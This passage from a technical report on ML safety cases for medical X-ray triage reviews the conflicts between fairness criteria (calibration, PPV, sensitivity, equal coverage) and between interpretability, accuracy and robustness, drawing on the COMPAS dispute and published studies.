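Equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups is similar to calibration but not the same. If most flagged patients have a predicted risk of 90% in one group and 60% in the other, the scores can be calibrated in both groups while the PPVs differ.

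### From the courts to medicine

Both papers respond to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

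Both sides' figures were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Even if positive predictive value and sensitivity were equal across the two groups, those base rates would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The theorems assume that the recorded outcomes are true, which is a weak point in any argument that relies on these theorems. In criminal justice data, "reoffending" means a new arrest, and police may arrest members of one group more readily. Medical records have a similar problem if one group sees doctors less often and so has more undiagnosed disease.

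Still, base rates in medicine often differ for reasons unrelated to bias. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, mention Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder about 100 times as common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry as in non-Jewish infants. A test with the same sensitivity and PPV in both groups would need a false-positive rate about 100 times as high among the Ashkenazi infants. The groups can also be hospitals. At the two hospitals mentioned earlier, 4.3% and 32.9% of films showed fluid around the lungs, so a test with equal sensitivity and PPV at both would need a false-positive rate about 11 times as high at the second.

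### Keeping calibration and one kind of parity

A developer can keep calibration and settle for less parity. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with one equality between groups, such as equal average scores for the ill, but not with two. They also show that when a developer can't improve the model further, they can reach that one equality by replacing the predictions for a random share of the better-served group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because people chosen at random from the group have the disease at that rate.

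Suppose group A has a base rate of 20% and its ill patients average a score of 60%, while group B has a base rate of 10% and its ill patients average 50%. To lower the average for A's ill patients to 50%, the software has to replace its predictions for a quarter of A's patients with the 20% base rate, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. The average score of A's healthy patients then rises from 10% to 12.5%, further from B's 5.6%. If the clinic flags scores above 30%, the software also passes everyone in that quarter as normal, whatever their X-rays show.

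Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It does nothing for the worse-served group and only makes the model worse for the other one. It also chooses at random whose information to ignore, which would be very hard to defend to a patient whose collapsed lung went unreported. Another method might spread the harm more evenly within the group. But they prove that, unless the original models can be improved, no method that satisfies both calibration and the chosen equality can make fewer errors than theirs.

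How much this worsens predictions depends on the data. In a test on the heart-disease records of 906 adults, Pleiss and colleagues counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm and compared middle-aged patients with older ones. The weighted errors were already almost equal, so equalising them worsened predictions only slightly, although the two groups still got different mixtures of errors. With COMPAS, equalising the false positives was impossible because it would have required a model for white defendants that did worse than giving all of them the same score. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the most useful change there would be to collect more data, or more informative data, to improve predictions for black defendants.

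### Separate thresholds

A clinic can also leave the scores alone and use a different threshold for each group. The next example, again with invented numbers, has 1,000 patients in each group, base rates of 20% and 10%, and scores that are perfectly calibrated in both:

| Score | Group A: patients (ill) | Group B: patients (ill) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 150 (120) | 50 (40) |
| 30% | 150 (45) | 50 (15) |
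| 5% | 700 (35) | 900 (45) |

These are the results of three choices of threshold:

| Thresholds | Sensitivity, A / B | PPV, A / B | False alarms, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for both | 82.5% / 55% | 55% / 55% | 135 / 45 |
| 50% for both | 60% / 40% | 80% / 80% | 30 / 10 |
| 50% for A, 20% for B | 60% / 55% | 80% / 55% | 30 / 45 |

Separate thresholds for the two groups bring the sensitivities close together without changing the scores. But the clinic then flags a patient in group B with a 30% chance of disease and not a patient in group A with the same chance. The clinic also has to know each patient's group, and Romano and colleagues point out that the law sometimes forbids using that information.

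Setting the thresholds doesn't require retraining. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes an existing procedure for demographic parity. Starting from 50%, a program moves the two thresholds in opposite directions until the gap in positive predictions is within a chosen limit. The smaller group's threshold moves further, because changing its rate by a given amount affects fewer people. For example, if the groups make up 80% and 20% of patients, raising the larger group's threshold to 56% means lowering the smaller group's to 25%. A clinic could use a similar search to equalise sensitivity. Adjusting thresholds after training often loses more accuracy than building parity into training, and Sakata and Fukuchi reduce this loss by training the model with the later adjustment in mind.

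Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a wide range of parity measures, the best compromises between parity and the decision-maker's goals use a separate threshold for each group, whatever technique produces them. Leaving sex or race out of the model's inputs doesn't necessarily prevent this. In one of their examples, a model trained for parity behaved as if it had separate thresholds, even though its inputs didn't include group membership.

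They also found that some parity measures, such as equal PPV, lead to upper limits, where the rule selects people with lower probabilities and rejects those with higher ones. If a clinic has to lower the PPV in group A to match group B, it can flag patients with middling scores and leave those most likely to be ill unflagged. A developer who sets a target for PPV should therefore check which patients the resulting rule leaves unflagged.

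### Levelling down

A clinic could reach the last row of the table from either of the other two. If it starts with a threshold of 50% for both groups and lowers B's to 20%, it finds 15 more ill patients in B but also raises 35 more false alarms. If it starts with 20% for both and raises A's to 50%, it misses 45 more ill patients in A and finds no more in B. The gap in sensitivity is 5 points either way.

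Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second route levelling down, because it achieves parity by making results worse for the better-off group without benefiting anyone else. They blame the usual practice of choosing the most accurate model that satisfies a parity target. In the example, raising A's threshold increases accuracy because it avoids 105 false alarms and adds 45 misses, and accuracy counts the two equally. Raising B's sensitivity to A's level would instead lower accuracy, because it would mean flagging patients with a score of 5%, and 19 in 20 of them are healthy. A program that maximises accuracy will therefore reach parity by levelling down, even when a missed diagnosis is far worse than a false alarm.

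Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with slightly larger decision trees. With each of the three parity measures they tried, the toolkit closed the gap partly by making results worse for the better-off group. They also cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for computer vision equalised sensitivity by lowering it, on average, for every group. Rivas and Frank's parity budget worked similarly, mostly by finding fewer of the high-earning men.

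Some losses to the better-off group are justified. If radiologists can urgently read only 200 films a day, giving more of those places to group B leaves fewer for group A, but patients in B benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody. They propose minimum rates instead, such as a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group, which a developer can't meet by making the model worse for anyone. Like the AMLAS approach, minimum rates allow groups to differ above the minimum. With or without minimum rates, a safety case should report each group's sensitivity before and after a parity correction, because levelling down can't be detected from the gap alone.

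### Calibration on many groups

A model can be calibrated for women as a whole while overestimating risk for young women and underestimating it for old women. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration on each of a large collection of overlapping groups, such as women, people over 80, and women over 80.

One way to calibrate a model within each group is to correct it repeatedly. A program looks for a group and a range of scores where the average score differs from the actual rate of disease by more than a set tolerance, shifts those scores to match, and searches again. Each correction reduces the average squared error, so the process eventually stops. The 2017 paper proved that a suitable model exists for any collection of large groups, and that it needs to be only slightly more complex than the descriptions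 of the groups.

Multicalibration therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but it needs a lot of data. Two sexes, four age bands and three makes of scanner give 24 combinations, and dividing each into ten score ranges gives 240 cells. With 100 films in a cell, a clinic can estimate a disease rate near 80% only to within about 8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Getting 100 films in every cell would take at least 24,000 films, and in practice many more, because high scores are rare.

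Multicalibration is still subject to the impossibility result, so any two groups in the collection with different base rates will have unequal error rates. Multicalibration suits a developer who has decided that accurate probabilities matter most and wants them for more than a few broad groups.

### Equal coverage

Conformal prediction sets that contain the right diagnosis for 90% of all patients may do so for 94% of one group and 82% of another. Romano and colleagues proposed equal coverage, a form of group parity, as a remedy. The developer calculates a separate threshold from each group's held-out cases. If a group's new cases resemble its held-out ones, that group gets at least the promised coverage. With no tied scores, average coverage lies between 90% and 91% for a group with 99 held-out cases, and between 90% and 95% for a group with 19. Coverage from any one sample of 19 may fall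 well outside that range.

Equal coverage usually makes the sets less equal in size. Raising coverage in the group that is harder for the model to predict means including less likely answers, so that group's sets grow. The easier group's sets can exclude more answers, so they shrink. Romano and colleagues tested this on survey data from 15,656 Americans, predicting how much medical care each person used. A single threshold gave everyone intervals of the same length, 2.91 on a logarithmic scale, but covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Separate thresholds covered about 90% of each group, with average lengths of 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people.

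Romano and colleagues defend the unequal interval lengths as honest, because a long interval shows that the model's predictions are less certain for that group and may prompt someone to collect better data. However, the loss of precision can be considerable. *FedCF* (2025) reports that stricter parity requirements increase the overall average size of prediction sets.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether equal coverage helps people make equally good decisions. They recruited 600 people online and assigned 200 to each of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, or recognising the emotion in a voice recording. Within each task, they randomly assigned 50 people to each of four conditions: working unaided, seeing sets from a single threshold, seeing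 sets from separate thresholds, or seeing sets from a method that fixes the average set size. Everyone answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones, for 30,000 answers in all.

The table compares the two conformal methods, both aiming for 90% coverage. The groups are four age categories for the photographs, and women and men for the other tasks. Cresswell and colleagues measured benefit by dividing the odds of a right answer with the sets by the odds without them. The last column shows how much larger this ratio was for the group that gained most than for the group that gained least.

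| Task | Thresholds | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in average set size | Inequality of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Single | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 26% |
| Photographs | Separate | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 51% |
| Biographies | Single | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 12% |
| Biographies | Separate | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 33% |
| Voices | Single | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1% |
| Voices | Separate | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 28% |

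Separate thresholds made coverage more equal but benefits less equal on every task. For photographs of young people, they raised the odds of a right answer by 37%. For photographs of older people, they lowered the odds by 9%, although a drop that small could be chance. The likely explanation is that only a short list helps people choose, so the group the model already handled well gained most.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead, but in their own data set size can't be the only thing that matters. On the biographies, the method that fixes the average set size produced sets of almost the same size for women and men, with a gap of 0.01, yet the benefit was still 34% larger for women.

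In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with language models in place of people, which let them test five conformal methods on four datasets. Benefits were again more equal when gaps in set size were smaller, and less equal when gaps in coverage were smaller. Single and separate thresholds ranked in the same order as they had with people, but the amounts of inequality differed widely. With separate thresholds, inequality on the voice task was 79% for the models and 28% for people. The method they favour sets thresholds for clusters of similar answers instead of groups of people.

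None of this research involved doctors, and a doctor may use a prediction set differently. Short lists help if she picks the likeliest diagnosis from the list, but coverage matters more if she uses it to rule diseases out, because a missing diagnosis is then dangerous. She would then also want coverage among the patients who have the disease, which equal coverage doesn't guarantee. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proves that the two kinds of coverage can't both be perfectly equal across groups. In the same paper, a method designed for equal coverage still covered about 65% of low-income men and 55% of low-income women. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) keeps a coverage guarantee for each group while trying to reduce disparities at a finer level.

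### Which criterion a safety argument needs

The choice depends on what each kind of error does to patients. Suppose a missed diagnosis is r times as harmful as a false alarm. Flagging a patient with probability p of disease then reduces expected harm whenever p × r is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1/(1 + r).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag everyone with a probability above 10%. The argument for calibration within groups and a single threshold is that together they cause the least total harm the model's scores allow in each group, and they treat patients with the same risk alike. In the earlier example, a threshold of 10% flags the same patients as one of 20%. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 9, the harm is 450 in each group. Raising group A's threshold to 50% nearly equalises sensitivity, but it increases A's harm to 750 and leaves group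 B's unchanged.

The case for equal sensitivity is that an ill patient in group B has a 45% chance of being passed as normal, compared with 17.5% for an ill patient in group A. She could fairly object to this, even though fewer people in her group are ill. Part of the difference arises because the same shadow on an X-ray is weaker evidence of a disease that is rarer in her group. But part may arise because the model reads her group's films badly. Calibration can't rule that out, because a model that ignored every film in group B and gave each patient a score of 10%, the rate of illness in the group, would be perfectly calibrated.

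Equal PPV has a narrower justification. If a flag means an 80% chance of disease in men and 55% in women, doctors have a reason to take flags on women less seriously and may dismiss some correct ones. Equal PPV can't support a claim about missed disease, because PPV leaves out patients the software doesn't flag.

Equal false-positive rates across groups make most sense when a false alarm does more harm than a missed case, such as when a positive result leads directly to surgery or a drug with severe side effects. Healthy people in one group should not face more of that risk merely because others in their group are ill. The argument for equal rates is much weaker in X-ray triage, where a false alarm usually just means that a radiologist reads the image sooner.

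For a triage tool, then, the safety case most needs a minimum sensitivity for each group, which protects ill patients without rewarding levelling down. It also needs calibration within groups if doctors see the scores or the clinic uses them to set its threshold. The developer can let false-positive rates differ but should explain the difference, with the help of Chouldechova's identity. For example, if two groups have base rates of 20% and 10% but equal sensitivity and PPV, the first group's false-positive rate would be 2.25 times the second's. If it is four times as high, the base rates don't fully explain the difference, and the developer has to look for another cause.

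## Interpretability against the other three properties

A developer can make a model understandable by building one that people can read, or by adding post-hoc explanations to one they can't. Readable models may be less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much. Post-hoc explanations don't change the model's accuracy, but they may misrepresent how it works, possibly more for some groups than for others.

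### Are readable models less accurate?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the idea that accuracy and interpretability must trade off a myth. Her main evidence comes from tabular data, which are records with named columns such as age and blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly.

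Rudin also cites a three-rule model, based on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Having fewer inputs also brings a kind of robustness to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms contain a mistake, compared with 3% of three-item forms.

Much of the later evidence concerns additive models. These compute a score as

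constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …,

where each f is a curve that a person can plot and inspect. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. But the cost of readability depends on the data, as two of the datasets in Koike (2026), in *BAM*, show. The EBM (explainable boosting machine) is a popular additive model, and BAM is Koike's own.

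| Model | Diabetes, AUC (higher is better) | Bike rentals, typical error per hour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.825 | 142 |
| EBM, one curve per input | 0.829 | 100 |
| EBM, with pairs of inputs | 0.831 | 49 |
| BAM, 15 simple components | 0.824 | 66 |

For diabetes, even the simplest model loses almost nothing. Bike rentals are different because the inputs interact. Eight in the morning is busy on a working day and quiet on a Sunday, and separate curves for the hour and the type of day can't represent this.

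Larger benchmarks now favour black boxes. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods for tabular data with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The best EBM entry scored 1,292 and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored 1,532, so LightGBM should win on about four datasets in five. Its wins are mostly small, though. Switching to the best method for each dataset would cut EBM's error by 14.4% on average and LightGBM's by 8.3%, so EBM's errors were only about 7% larger than LightGBM's.

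Black boxes have since widened their lead in accuracy. On the TabArena leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), LightGBM scores 1,411 and the leading model, Kumo-Tabular, scores 1,957. Rudin's claim was therefore easier to defend in 2018 than today. It may still hold for a particular hospital's data, which a developer can check by training both kinds of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. A developer should therefore try several readable models before concluding that readability reduces accuracy.

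Images and language are harder for readable models. A pixel means nothing by itself, and moving the patient two centimetres changes nearly every pixel's value. A model that adds up a weight for each word can't distinguish "effusion but no pneumothorax" from "pneumothorax but no effusion", because both contain the same words. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy.

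### Are simple models easier to understand?

Koike argues that additive models often aren't readable in practice. The curves and surfaces that an EBM learns can be so irregular that an expert can't check them against medical knowledge. BAM restricts each component to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. On the bike data, this restriction makes BAM's error about a third larger than that of an EBM with pairwise terms, so a model simple enough to check may sacrifice more accuracy than comparisons with EBMs suggest.

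Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested people's understanding directly. In their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used two or eight features, and only some participants could see the model's weights. Those who saw a two-feature model's weights were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing the weights did not help people decide when to follow the model, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

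The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, so a readable model may still be useful to engineers who audit it over several weeks. But a safety case can't assume that users will catch errors just because they can see the formula.

### Networks rebuilt to be interpretable

The B-cos transform is an attempt to make image networks more readable by design. A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its input x by a set of weights w and adds up the results, which gives |w| × |x| × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and computes

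|x| × |cos θ|^B, with the sign of cos θ.

If B is 2, a close match with a cosine of 0.9 counts as 0.81, while a poor match of 0.3 counts as only 0.09. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. For any one image, the network also reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels, and a developer can display the weights in that sum as an exact summary of the calculation.

Hesse and colleagues compared 12 B-cos models with standard versions of the same networks:

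| Measure | Standard | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to attacks | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Robustness to other styles of image | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Calibration error | 0.0033 | 0.0115 |

The drop in accuracy is small and could be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. For most uses, corruption matters more than attacks, because both versions are very easy to attack. The robustness scores are shares of clean accuracy, so the standard models classify roughly 45% of corrupted images correctly and the B-cos models only about 20%. A developer who compared only accuracy on clean images would think that interpretability barely reduced performance.

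These results concern one technique, so they don't show that every interpretable network is fragile. Developers usually train B-cos networks with a different loss function from standard classifiers, so the transform may not cause the whole difference. Temperature scaling might reduce the calibration error, but it can't restore accuracy on corrupted images.

### How simplicity can create inequity

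Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, study rules that rank people for something scarce, such as a college place. They call a rule simple if it groups people who differ in some respect and gives everyone in a group the group's average score. Dropping a variable does this, as does using a shallow decision tree.

An invented college has 80 places and 200 applicants, who differ only in their essays and backgrounds. Whatever their background, 90% of applicants with strong essays would graduate, compared with 50% of those with weak essays. Sixty of the 100 advantaged applicants have strong essays, but only 20 of the 100 disadvantaged applicants do, because they went to poorer schools. To simplify its rule, the college stops reading essays. This merges the strong and weak categories, so every applicant gets the average score of 66% and the college fills its places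 by lottery.

| Rule | Places for advantaged / disadvantaged | Share who graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Read every essay | 60 / 20 | 90% |
| Read no essays | 40 / 40 | 66% |
| Read no essays, but use background | 80 / 0 | 74% |
| Read only disadvantaged applicants' essays | 33 / 47 | 70% |

When the college reads essays, an applicant's background adds no information. If it stops reading them, background becomes a clue to essay quality, with average scores of 74% for advantaged applicants and 58% for disadvantaged ones. A college that wants as many graduates as possible will then prefer an advantaged applicant with a weak essay to a disadvantaged one with a strong essay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that when one group is disadvantaged, simplifying in this way always creates an incentive to use group membership against it.

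They also prove that there is a more complex rule that is at least as good as the simple one for both accuracy and the disadvantaged group's share of places, and sometimes better for both. The last row gives an example. The better rule need not be the full model, since reading every essay gives disadvantaged applicants half as many places as the lottery does. Under the rule in the last row, the college reads only one group's essays, which it might struggle to justify to an advantaged applicant with a strong essay.

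The theorem covers only rules that merge people, so it doesn't directly apply to an additive model that keeps every input. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that readable rules may be easier to audit for bias. A developer who drops an input to make a diagnostic model more readable can check for this problem by comparing sensitivity in each group before and after the change.

### Explanations that serve some groups worse

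The fidelity of a post-hoc explanation is how closely it matches the model it explains. Rudin points out that fidelity can't be perfect, since an explanation that always matched the model would be a readable replacement for it. The mismatches may also be unevenly distributed. Suppose a developer fits a simple model to imitate an X-ray tool, using films from 800 men and 200 women. It might reproduce the tool's output for 95% of the men and 80% of the women, and the overall figure of 92% would hide the gap. Doctors would then get misleading reasons more often for women, even if the tool detected disease equally well in both groups. Cresswell cites research that found such gaps to be quite common in post-hoc explanations of neural networks.

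Parity corrections can also create a mismatch between an explanation and the decision. If a clinic uses separate thresholds for two groups, a heat map may help explain why two patients both scored 30%, but not why the clinic flagged only one of them.

Explanations can also hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute. LIME alters an input many times and records how the model's output changes, but many of the altered inputs don't resemble any real case. In 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that relied on race for realistic records and on a harmless feature for unrealistic ones, so LIME could rank the harmless feature as the most important.

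An explanation can also wrongly suggest that a model uses a feature, even when nobody intends to deceive. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race as an input to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that the linear model may show a dependence only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) concludes that post-hoc explanation methods can't certify that a model reasons in the same way about every group. If a model takes race or sex as an input, an assessor can test for direct use by changing that entry and rerunning the model. This test won't detect indirect use through a postcode, for example, and it can't be run on an X-ray, which has no entry for race or sex. But an assessor doesn't need an explanation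 to measure whether the model misses more disease in one group.

Some recent work optimises accuracy, parity and explanation quality together. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, measure the stability of an explanation by making several small changes to the input and averaging

1 / (1 + distance between the old and new explanations).

A stability score of 1 means the explanation didn't change. The MESD measure compares average stability between groups such as black women and white men, and gives most weight to comparisons that involve the least stable explanations. The researchers then ran a genetic search over settings such as the learning rate and decision threshold to find models with high AUC, a small gap in positive predictions and a low MESD.

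On the Adult Income data, the selected models had a slightly higher AUC than an ordinary network and a parity gap of 12.7 percentage points, compared with the network's 30.5. MESD fell from 0.0012 to 0.0006, a difference too small to notice. The improvement was larger on the reoffending data, where stability ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across groups for the ordinary network and from 0.89 to 0.92 for the selected model. The parity gap there fell from 26 to 5.5 points, but the gap in error rates between groups rose from 4.2 to 9.7 points.

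Parity and equal stability sometimes conflicted. On German credit data, the choice that reduced the parity gap to about 2 points had an MESD of 0.0007, while another had a gap of 11 points and an MESD of 0.0001. All these results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the search scored candidate models on the test data. Equal stability is also a weak goal by itself, because explanations can be perfectly stable and still be wrong for everyone.

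Simpler models may narrow the gap in stability between groups. In *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a logistic regression with reweighted training data had the smallest or joint smallest gap on all four datasets, while a neural network trained to reduce bias had a larger gap on every one. The samples were small, with explanations for only 100 people.

### Fragile explanations

Adversarial training can make explanations of image models look better. It discourages reliance on weak clues, so maps of the pixels the network responds to tend to follow visible shapes instead of looking like noise. Cresswell notes that the benefit doesn't reliably extend to other kinds of data, where adversarial training can even reduce fidelity. A map that looks sensible may also persuade a doctor that the network is right when it isn't.

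An attacker can also leave a prediction alone and change its explanation. This is possible because many explanations depend on how steeply the output rises, not on the output itself. Take a model with two inputs and the score

2a + 0.01 × sin(500b).

The second term never contributes more than 0.01, so b hardly affects the output. But the slope with respect to b is 5 × cos(500b), which is 5 when b is 0 and about 0 when b is 0.00314. A method that ranks inputs by slope will rank b as the most important input in the first case and as irrelevant in the second. Deep networks can have similar ripples, and ordinary scanner noise might be enough to change an explanation.

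LIME has another source of instability, which is chance. To explain a prediction for an X-ray, it works like this:

1. The program divides the film into patches, perhaps 50 of them.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches blanked out.
3. It runs the model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
5. It fits a linear model by choosing a constant c and a value v for each patch that minimise the sum over copies of weight × (model's output − c − sum of v over visible patches)², usually keeping only a few patches.
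6. It highlights the patches with the largest values.

A second run blanks out different patches and gets different values. Suppose the true values of the two most important patches are 0.30 and 0.27, and with 100 copies each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the two patches come out in the wrong order about one time in three. With 10,000 copies, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the order is almost never wrong.

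Using more copies therefore solves the problem of chance, but requires running the model more often. Fixing the random numbers makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. Neither step removes the effect of the developer's choices, such as patch size and how quickly the weights fall with distance. A safety case that relies on LIME should state these settings and report how often the top patches change between runs.

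### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The radiologists described earlier raised fewer false alarms when they saw explanations. But average performance can improve even if explanations don't help when the model is wrong, which is when a safety case needs them most. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested people on judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and people did no better with them than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

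In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician was meant to judge two cases alone, then three with help from a standard model and three with help from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of heart failure to anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the models' predictions and 226 to see heat maps as well.

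Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased models was far larger than the benefit from the standard model. Heat maps hardly helped clinicians using the biased models, even though they could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but a developer can't cite it as evidence of one. Clinicians might also be more careful with real patients than in an online survey, or they might have less time.

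Explanations can reduce overreliance on an AI when they make its answers easy to check. In the five studies reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. They relied less on its wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much quicker than solving the maze themselves. A heat map rarely makes an X-ray reading much quicker to check, because it shows the doctor where to look but she still has to interpret the film herself.

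### Explanations for users, developers and assessors

The interpretability argument pattern requires an explanation to suit its audience, and different audiences need different evidence that the explanation works. A doctor has to decide about one patient, often within a minute or two. An explanation works for doctors if seeing it leads them to reject more of the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

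A developer looking for faults across thousands of cases can tolerate unreliable explanations, because a false lead wastes only an afternoon and a true one may reveal a dangerous shortcut. For example, if heat maps often highlight chest drains, the developer can check whether the model relies on them. Readable models are especially useful at this stage, as in the New York grid project, and a developer may learn something from building one even if a black box is deployed.

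A few convincing heat maps are weak evidence that a safety case is true, because its author may have chosen the explanations that look best. Rudin complains that researchers often show an image model's explanation only for the correct answer. In one of her examples, the map that supposedly explains the answer "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "flute". An assessor can ask for the maps for wrong answers too, choose the cases, and rerun the explanation method with other settings. If the developer claims that the model doesn't rely on chest drains, the assessor should ask for the model's sensitivity on X-rays without them.

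## Whether the conflicts appear across many models

Most of these conflicts come from studies of two properties at a time. Two broader works seem to disagree about how common they are. Cresswell found documented cases of harm between every pair of five properties, while Hesse and colleagues measured 326 image classifiers and found that most good qualities improve together.

### A collection of conflicts

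The five properties in Cresswell's review are fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, which here mainly means conformal prediction. For each of the ten possible pairs, Cresswell describes cases in which improving one property damaged the other, and cases of the reverse. In one cited study, researchers tested six defences against attacks, and all six made it easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

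Cresswell deliberately collected harmful cases, so the review can help decide what to check but can't show how often such damage occurs. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) gives a more mixed list. For instance, it reports that training against attacks can raise accuracy when the training set is small, because it reduces memorisation of the data, but is likely to lower accuracy when the set is large.

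Cresswell illustrates the danger with SiloBank, a fictional bank that uses a model to decide on credit card applications. One team approves the model's robustness and explanations, and another confirms that it treats protected groups fairly. The privacy team wants better protection, so the developers retrain the model with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from it about a single customer. The privacy team approves the new version, and the bank starts using it without repeating the fairness test. Months later, a married couple with shared finances complain that only one of them got the card, and the bank's auditors find that the model heavily disadvantages women.

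SiloBank's fairness result was correct, but only for a model the bank no longer used. The bank is invented, but researchers have documented the side effect. The usual method caps the size of each customer's gradient during training and then adds noise. Suppose the cap is 1. A customer whom the model already predicts well might have a gradient of 0.8, which stays the same, while one from a poorly served group might have a gradient of 4, which is cut to 1. The second customer's influence on the model falls from five times the first's to 1.25 times, so the model learns less from the people it serves worst.

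### The comparison of 326 classifiers

Hesse and colleagues took published models that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and computed nine measures for each:

| Measure | How they computed it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of clean images classified correctly |
| Robustness to attacks | Accuracy under a one-step and a ten-step attack, divided by clean accuracy |
| Robustness to corruptions | Accuracy on damaged images, divided by clean accuracy |
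| Robustness to other domains | Accuracy on five sets of sketches, silhouettes and similar images, divided by clean accuracy |
| Calibration error | ECE combined with a variant that adapts the bins and treats each class separately |
| Class balance | 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, combined with the same figure for confidence |
| Object focus | 1 minus the accuracy lost when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own |
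| Shape bias | Share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a cat with an elephant's skin |
| Size | Number of parameters |

They then compared matched groups of models that differ mainly in one respect. The table shows five of their ten comparisons. Each cell gives the average for the standard models, followed by the average for the alternative models.

| Alternative | Accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | Other domains | Calibration error | Class balance |
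|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training set (Transformers) | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.0046 / 0.0027 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| Pre-training without labels, then full training | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.0034 / 0.0045 | 0.79 / 0.81 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.12 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.0056 / 0.0068 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
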